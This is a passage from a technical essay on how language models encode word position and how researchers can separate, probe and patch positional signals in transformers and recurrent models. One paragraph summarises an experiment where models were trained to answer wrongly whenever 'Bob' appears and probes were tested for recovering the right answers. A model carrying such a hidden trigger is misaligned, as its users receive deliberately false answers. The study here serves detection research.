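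The hidden state of each name or country is thus the sum of a content part and an order part. The tags don't run into the binding problem, because each name and country has its own hidden state. But the order part depends on k, not on the token index. Adding "I will find out that" before a text moves every name five words later and leaves k unchanged.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that such tags lie approximately in order along one direction. They gave Llama-2-7B a list of seven boxes with different contents and moved the hidden state of the first box along this direction. In one example, the model's answer for that box changed from "coffee" to "stone", which was in the second box, and then to "map", which was in the third. With larger steps, the answers sometimes repeated or skipped an item.

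In longer lists this signal becomes less precise. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated it from two alternatives with pairs of texts such as these:

- "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea." What does Tim love?
- "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea." What does Ann love?

They ran the model on the first text but replaced the hidden state at the end of the question with the one from the second text. If that state contains Ann's place in the list, the model should take the second item in the first text and answer "jam". If it contains the name Ann, the answer should be "ale". If it points to the answer already found in the second text, the answer should be "pie".

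With 20 groups of items, a group's place in the list determined the answers near the beginning and end. In the middle, place accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's answers, and the model relied more on the other two signals. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the indicated place, so the positional signal was still present there but blurred. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models from three families.

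### An encoding that counts selected tokens

Designers can also build the attention layer so that position depends on content. According to Abu Ayyash, contextual position encoding, which Golovneva and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this with learned soft gates on queries and keys.

A gate can set how much each token between a query and an earlier key adds to the distance between them. If every gate is 1, the result is the ordinary distance in tokens. If the gates are 1 at full stops and 0 elsewhere, the distance is the number of sentence boundaries between the query and the key. The step sizes in Mamba-2 also give some tokens more weight than others, but they depend only on the tokens being counted. Gates that also depend on the query would let a model measure distance in sentences for one query and in tokens for another.

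Under such an encoding, token 50 might be in the second sentence of one text and the fifth sentence of another. The average hidden state at token 50 then mixes both cases, and the difference between them goes into the remainder.

### What a large remainder means

A remainder can be large even when a hidden state depends only on one word and its position. Suppose word A is encoded as +1 and word B as −1, and the network multiplies this number by a position vector, which is (1, 0) at position 1 and (0, 1) at position 2. The states at position 1 are then (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B, and those at position 2 are (0, 1) for A and (0, −1) for B.

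If both words are equally common, the average at each position is (0, 0), so the positional component is the same everywhere. No linear probe can separate the positions either, because the midpoint between the two words' states is the same at both positions. Position is still easy to read from which entry is nonzero.

The content component does little better. For A it is (0.5, 0.5), the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and half of the variance is left in the remainder. With T perpendicular position vectors, the remainder's share is (T − 1)/T, or 90% for ten positions. Interactions of this kind could account for part of the variance left over in the attention-only French encoder. A large remainder therefore shows that the additive split is incomplete, but not that positional information is absent. Song and Zhong suggest a non-linear decomposition of their residual as a next step.

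Replacing a hidden state, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, can distinguish the two cases. The researcher needs two texts with the same word at the same token index but a different order before it, such as "A B C" and "B A C". The states at C have the same positional and content components, so they can differ only in their remainders. The researcher runs the network on the first text, but replaces its state at C with the one from the second. If the output now follows the order "B A", the remainder contains positional information that the network uses. If the output doesn't change, the network didn't need that information from that state. To test for position within a line, the two texts would have the last line break at different distances from the word.

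If a recurrent network without attention can repeat both texts correctly, its output must follow the replacement state, so the remainder must contain the order. This applies to the tree of histories that such networks form. In a transformer, later layers may also get the order from other positions, so an unchanged output is conclusive only if the researcher replaces the states at those positions too.

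A probe is a weaker test. If it can predict position from the remainder for words it did not see in training, positional information is present, but the information may still be there if the probe fails. In the 64-entry GRUs of Csordás and colleagues, a linear probe and a small non-linear one both failed to read the sequence from the final state, although the networks repeated 97% of sequences correctly. A probe that removed one symbol at a time read the sequence almost perfectly.

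Replacing a whole state shows that the information is there but not what form it takes. To learn the form, the researcher has to change only the suspected position code, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count. In its version of this test, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) estimates the tag vectors from half of the names or other entities and applies them to the other half, so that a successful exchange can't depend on the particular words. If replacing the whole state changes the order of the output but exchanging an added vector does not, the network stores the order in some other way, such as a product or a difference in scale.

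## What does this mean for interpreting different architectures?

Researchers who study how a model's hidden states encode sentiment or topic need to keep position from distorting their results. Those who study word order need to know whether the model uses the positional component that averaging reveals. Both can start with the same procedure, but the best place to intervene depends on how the architecture supplies positional information.

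### From averages to interventions

The procedure has five steps:

1. Cut windows of equal length at random from long documents, so that every position has nearly the same mix of words. Divide the windows into two halves.
2. Average the hidden states of the first half at each position. With M texts, the error of each average is about 1/√M of the typical variation between texts. If the positional component is 5% as large as that variation, 100 texts give an error twice the size of the signal, while 10,000 reduce it to a fifth.
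3. Subtract these averages from the hidden states of the second half. Treat the first few tokens separately, because their states can be many times as long as the others.
4. Measure what remains. Compare the variance before and after, and train a probe to predict position from the remainder. The probe has to be non-linear, because every position now has the same average and a linear probe must fail.
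5. Give a hidden state at position t the positional component of another position u, so that h_new = h − μ_t + μ_u, and check whether the output changes as if the word had moved. As a control, add a random vector of the same length.

Only the last step tests whether the model uses the positional component. If the probe in step 4 succeeds, the remainder contains positional information too, so moving the average won't move all of it.

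### When position looks like meaning

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model encodes the sentiment of film reviews, and collects the hidden state at the last word of each review. Positive reviews have 10 to 20 words and negative ones 15 to 25, with every length in each range equally common. The hidden state has two entries. The first is the word's position, and the second is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one.

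The first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance and points almost exactly along the position entry. Along this direction, 94% of the distance between the averages of the positive and negative reviews comes from length, and only 6% comes from the sentiment entry. The direction would still look like sentiment in a plot, because most positive reviews would lie towards one end and most negative reviews towards the other.

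A probe can make the same mistake. Even if the model didn't encode sentiment at all, a probe could classify 73% of the reviews correctly from position, because reviews of fewer than 15 words are always positive, those of more than 20 are always negative, and guessing would get half of the others right.

Subtracting the positional component solves the problem if the positional averages come from other texts. In the researcher's own sample, every review that ends at position 12 is positive, so the average there includes the sentiment. Subtracting this sample's averages would erase sentiment from 45% of the reviews. A simpler check is to test the probe only on reviews of 15 to 20 words, where a probe that relies on length does no better than chance.

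The risk that a probe picks up position instead of content is greatest in models with an added positional encoding, such as GPT-2, where position dominates one direction through most of the layers. In rotary models the positional component is usually smaller, but a probe can still use a small signal that reliably separates the groups.

### Where to intervene

An intervention should change position and leave as much else as possible intact. The previous sections suggest these places:

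| Source of position | Place to intervene | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Added encoding | positional directions in the residual stream | later layers read position from there |
| Rotary encoding | rotations of queries and keys | every layer applies them again |
| Attention sink | hidden state of the first token | later tokens all attend to it |
| Non-linear recurrence | the state, followed over several steps | each state depends on the last |
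| Linear recurrence | gates and short convolutions | they set the weights between positions |

Vision transformers illustrate the first two rows. In models with added position vectors, Mannes and colleagues could remove most of the positional structure through about 20 sparse autoencoder features, but in rotary models they had to edit the rotations. In a language model, switching off the rotations still leaves the positional information that comes from the causal mask.

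For sinks, replacing the first token's state is more informative than inspecting the tokens that attend to it. Ruscio and colleagues also show that a large attention weight is a poor guide to content. At the positions that received the most attention, a probe could not identify a text's topic better than chance. But the sink does pass on some information. In Qwen-2.5-3B, which has no start marker, the identity of the first word explained 91% of the variance along the main direction of one head's output. Researchers comparing two prompts in such a model should therefore give both the same first word.

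In a linear recurrence with token-dependent gates, a researcher can replace each token's decay with the average decay and leave the keys and values unchanged. The distance between two words then depends only on the number of tokens between them. If the output changes, the model was using the variable distance. In a non-linear recurrent network, a researcher can run the network without words, as Aitken and colleagues did, to see which path the state follows by itself. They can then shift the state along that path to test whether later steps depend on where the state is on the path.

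### Patching between prompts of different lengths

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another prompt. When the prompts have different lengths, the results are hard to interpret because the new state still encodes its position in the other prompt.

Compare "The capital of France is" with "The capital of the Netherlands is", counting each word as one token. The word "is" is at position 5 in the first prompt and position 6 in the second. Copying its state from the second prompt into the first inserts

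h = μ_6 + χ_is + Δh

where the model expects μ_5. Suppose the first prompt continues and a later head attends to the previous token by matching position vectors. The token at position 6 now finds no state marked 5, while the token at position 7 finds two states marked 6. The output may change for this reason alone, even if the state contains nothing about the country. Adding μ_5 − μ_6 to the copied state corrects the additive part of the error, but not any interaction between word and position.

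Matching the prompts by position instead doesn't help, because position 4 then pairs "France" with "the", so the two states differ in word and grammatical role as well as in country.

In a rotary model, copying a state to a new position in the residual stream causes less trouble, because the next layer rotates the state's query and key for the new position. Cached keys, however, have already been rotated for their original positions. If a researcher copies a key unchanged from position 6 to position 5, its attention score with a query at position 10 still reflects a distance of four tokens instead of five. To correct this, the researcher has to rotate each pair of entries in the key back by that pair's angle for one token.

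Copying a recurrent network's state after six words into step 5 puts the encoded position one step ahead, and later steps may never correct the error.

Some large models use mixture-of-experts layers, which send each hidden state to a few of their many subnetworks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a patch can change which subnetworks later layers use. A positional mismatch could have the same effect.

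The safest solution is to use prompts of equal length that differ in as few tokens as possible. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) replaced one token in each text, so every other token kept its position and only the effect of the replaced token could differ.

### Positional features in language models

Sparse autoencoders can make a smooth positional signal look like a set of separate categories. Suppose the positional components of 500 tokens form one turn of a circle, and an autoencoder is limited to one of ten evenly spaced features for each token. Each feature then covers about 50 neighbouring positions. A researcher would find ten features, each for a separate range of positions, although the model's signal changes continuously.

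*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If an autoencoder can use no more features per token than the number of dimensions in which the hidden states vary locally, it has to switch between sets of features for nearby states, even when it reconstructs them accurately. Finding features for position ranges in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model itself divides position into ranges. The bands of rows and columns in vision transformers could also come partly from the autoencoder.

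Researchers can find positional features or neurons by adapting the measure that Mannes and colleagues used for images, which divides a feature's average activation in its most active row by its average over the whole image. For text, ranges of tokens replace the rows. If a 512-token text is split into 16 equal ranges, the ratio is 1 for a feature that ignores position and 16 for one that is active in only one range.

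Word frequencies can also distort this measure. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) mentions a feature of Gemma 2 that responds to "The" at the start of a sentence. This feature will seem to mark the first position if every text in the sample begins with a new sentence, but not if the texts are windows cut at random.

### Separating the predictable from the new

Ordinary sparse autoencoders treat each hidden state as independent of the ones before it. Lubana and colleagues show that this assumption fits language models badly, since the states at the 500 preceding tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Part of this would occur by chance, because even 500 random vectors would span 22% of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's hidden states. The researchers also found that hidden states occupy more dimensions at later positions. Position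 therefore affects how the states vary as well as their average, and subtracting the positional component does not remove the effect on how they vary.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each hidden state into a predictable part and a novel part:

x_t ≈ D z_pred + D z_new

Both parts use the same dictionary of directions D. A small attention layer computes z_pred by combining the codes of earlier tokens, with the current state as the query. A sparse autoencoder then encodes the remainder as z_new. On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's hidden states, the same as the best ordinary autoencoder in the comparison.

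The predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance. A large vector common to all hidden states would produce this pattern, so some of the predictable part may just be the average hidden state.

In conversations, the predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly from early to late tokens. Ordinary autoencoder features showed neither pattern clearly. However, Lubana and colleagues used only the first 350 tokens of each conversation, and most of these excerpts contained a single exchange. The user's words came first, so position alone could separate many of them from the assistant's, as length separated the film reviews.

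The smooth change could also come from the analysis itself. The predictable codes of neighbouring tokens combine nearly the same earlier tokens, so these codes are similar even if the hidden states contain no positional signal. Shuffling the hidden states before analysing them would be a good control. If the predictable part still changed smoothly, the analyser's attention layer would be responsible.

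The results of another experiment are harder to explain by position. The researchers gave the model a random walk of 500 tokens through a small network of unrelated words, such as "apple" and "car". The walk can return to a word at any time, so a word's place in the network differs from its place in the text. The predictable part recovered the layout of the network. Editing it changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words, but editing the other codes did not work for any. This is evidence that, for those four words, the method captures context the model uses.

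### Training features to change slowly

Bhalla and colleagues keep the ordinary autoencoder but train a fifth of its features to stay similar from one token to the next. Let z_t be these features' activations at token t and s the cosine similarity. For text i in a batch, one of the two matching terms that they add to the training loss is

−log [ exp(s(z_t^i, z_(t−1)^i)) / Σ_j exp(s(z_t^i, z_(t−1)^j)) ]

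where j runs over all the texts in the batch. The term is small when a token resembles its own predecessor more than tokens from other texts. This should favour topics, which persist, over grammatical roles, which change with every word.

In Gemma 2, the resulting features explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for two standard autoencoders. Probes on these features were clearly better at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and almost as good at identifying parts of speech. In a smaller model, comparing each token with a random earlier token instead of the one just before it made probes 11 percentage points more accurate at identifying which question a token came from, but 10 points less accurate at identifying parts of speech.

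Position also changes slowly, so encoding it can lower the loss. If the pairs in a batch come from different positions, a feature for "around token 200" helps match a token with its predecessor. Drawing all the pairs in a batch from the same position would remove this advantage.

The evaluation could also reward probes for detecting position. Bhalla and colleagues took the last 20 tokens of each exam question, so tokens from long questions came from later positions than tokens from short ones. Questions in some subjects, such as history, often include a long passage, which would let a probe infer the subject partly from length. The effect may be small, because both models in the study use rotary encoding and have no position vectors in their input. Testing the probes on questions of equal length would show whether length affects the results.

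Length mattered when the researchers applied their method to human preference data. They compared average feature activations in the responses people chose and rejected. Features for violence and crime were more active in the rejected responses, and so were features for formal language and quotations. The researchers traced the latter difference to cases where people preferred a short, irrelevant answer to a long, harmful one. A positional feature would also differ between the two groups, because one group has more late tokens.

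### Tools that carry over to recurrent models

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three interpretability tools developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent language models. The first was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding the average difference between two groups of hidden states. Across seven behaviours, steering changed the probability of the targeted answer by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in a transformer of similar size.

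Position doesn't distort these steering vectors, because the two prompts in each pair differ only in the letter of the answer. Both hidden states come from the same position, so their positional components cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If the prompts had different lengths, the vector would also contain μ_t − μ_u.

Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state. They took the difference between the states produced by "Use French." and "Write in English." and added half of it to RWKV's state before the model answered a request for a story about dogs. RWKV wrote the story in French. The two prompts probably differ in their number of tokens, so the vector may also have slightly shifted the model's encoding of position, but a small shift in position wouldn't explain the change of language.

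The second tool, the tuned lens, uses a trained linear map at each layer to convert hidden states into predictions of the next word. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. To test the third tool, the researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever a prompt mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions without "Bob" and tested whether the probes could identify the right answers to hard questions with "Bob". Six kinds of probe scored 0.71 to 0.78 in Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 in the transformer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

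All three tools can work on the residual stream, which these recurrent models also have, so the tools' success is not surprising. Paulo and colleagues did not test tools that trace a computation through individual components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists basic questions about recurrent states as unanswered, including how the states store information and how to trace causes from one update to the next.

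### Similar features in different models

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the features of a small Mamba model with those of Pythia, a transformer of similar size. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens of text through them. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

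The best matches between Pythia and Mamba features had an average correlation of 0.74. Matching Pythia with a second Pythia that differed only in its random seed gave 0.76, and training the autoencoders twice on the same model gave 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, though, because it has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each feature had twice as many candidates to match.

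Most of the closest matches were simple features that respond to individual tokens, such as punctuation marks or digits. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A high correlation shows that two features respond to the same text, but not that the models compute them in the same way. A feature for the first token of a text would match almost perfectly in any two models that distinguish this token, whether they do so through a position vector, a causal mask or a recurrent state.

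Wang and colleagues also examined how Mamba performs the task that induction heads perform in transformers, which is to predict B when a text contains A followed by B and later A again. In Mamba, a short convolution in layer 17 combines A and B, and the model writes the result into its recurrent state at the token after B. A researcher who looked for this information at B would miss it. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same algorithm with a slight difference in timing.

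### One algorithm or several?

These similarities may arise because the models learned the same algorithm, or because the task forces different mechanisms to produce similar features and averages. One-to-one translation is an example of the second possibility. Any network that solves it by attending to the matching position through a dot product needs the largest score where the two positions are equal. The matching curves that Aitken and colleagues found in their recurrent and attention-only networks could therefore follow from the task, even if the networks use different mechanisms.

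Arora and colleagues compared mechanisms directly by training small models to look up a value in a list. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the model should answer 3. The researchers replaced the relevant key, here the first C, with another letter, and then restored the original hidden state at one token before the second layer. The table gives the probability of the right answer in their largest models, in per cent:

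| Model | Original text | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

In the transformer and in Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, the first layer attaches the key to its value, and the second layer uses this link to find the answer. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the answer has already reached the final token by the end of the first layer. This difference is clear even between models with similar accuracy.

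Further experiments weaken this contrast and show that the architecture alone doesn't determine the mechanism. Within Mamba's first layer, a short convolution moves information about the key to a nearby token, and the recurrent state then retrieves it. Mamba can't learn the task without a convolution that covers at least two tokens. But on a harder task, where a key and its value don't have to be neighbours, Mamba learned without the convolution and used the same two-layer method as the transformer.

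Whether Mamba and the transformer share an algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Both link neighbouring tokens and later look up the link, as Wang and colleagues say, but they store the link at different tokens and often in different layers. These details matter for predicting the effect of an intervention. Even within one model, a behaviour may not have a single location. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* examines such a case in Mamba-2, and its subtitle describes the causal localisation as non-unique, so I would treat one successful patch as evidence of a route, but not of the only one.

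Two tests could distinguish a shared code from a shared mechanism. The first is to fit a linear map from one network's encoder states to the other's, then run the second network's decoder on the converted states. If it still translates correctly, including for words and positions not used to fit the map, the two encoders use equivalent codes, though they may produce them in different ways.

The second test is to shift position once and observe the following steps. In one-to-one translation, a researcher could replace the decoder's positional component at step 7 with the one for step 8. The attention-only and recurrent decoders should then both translate word 8 one step early. At step 8, the attention-only decoder receives its usual position vector, so it should translate word 8 again and continue normally. A recurrent decoder that tracks position through its own state should translate word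 9 and stay one word ahead. If it translated word 8 again instead, its inputs or some other part of its state must have corrected its position.
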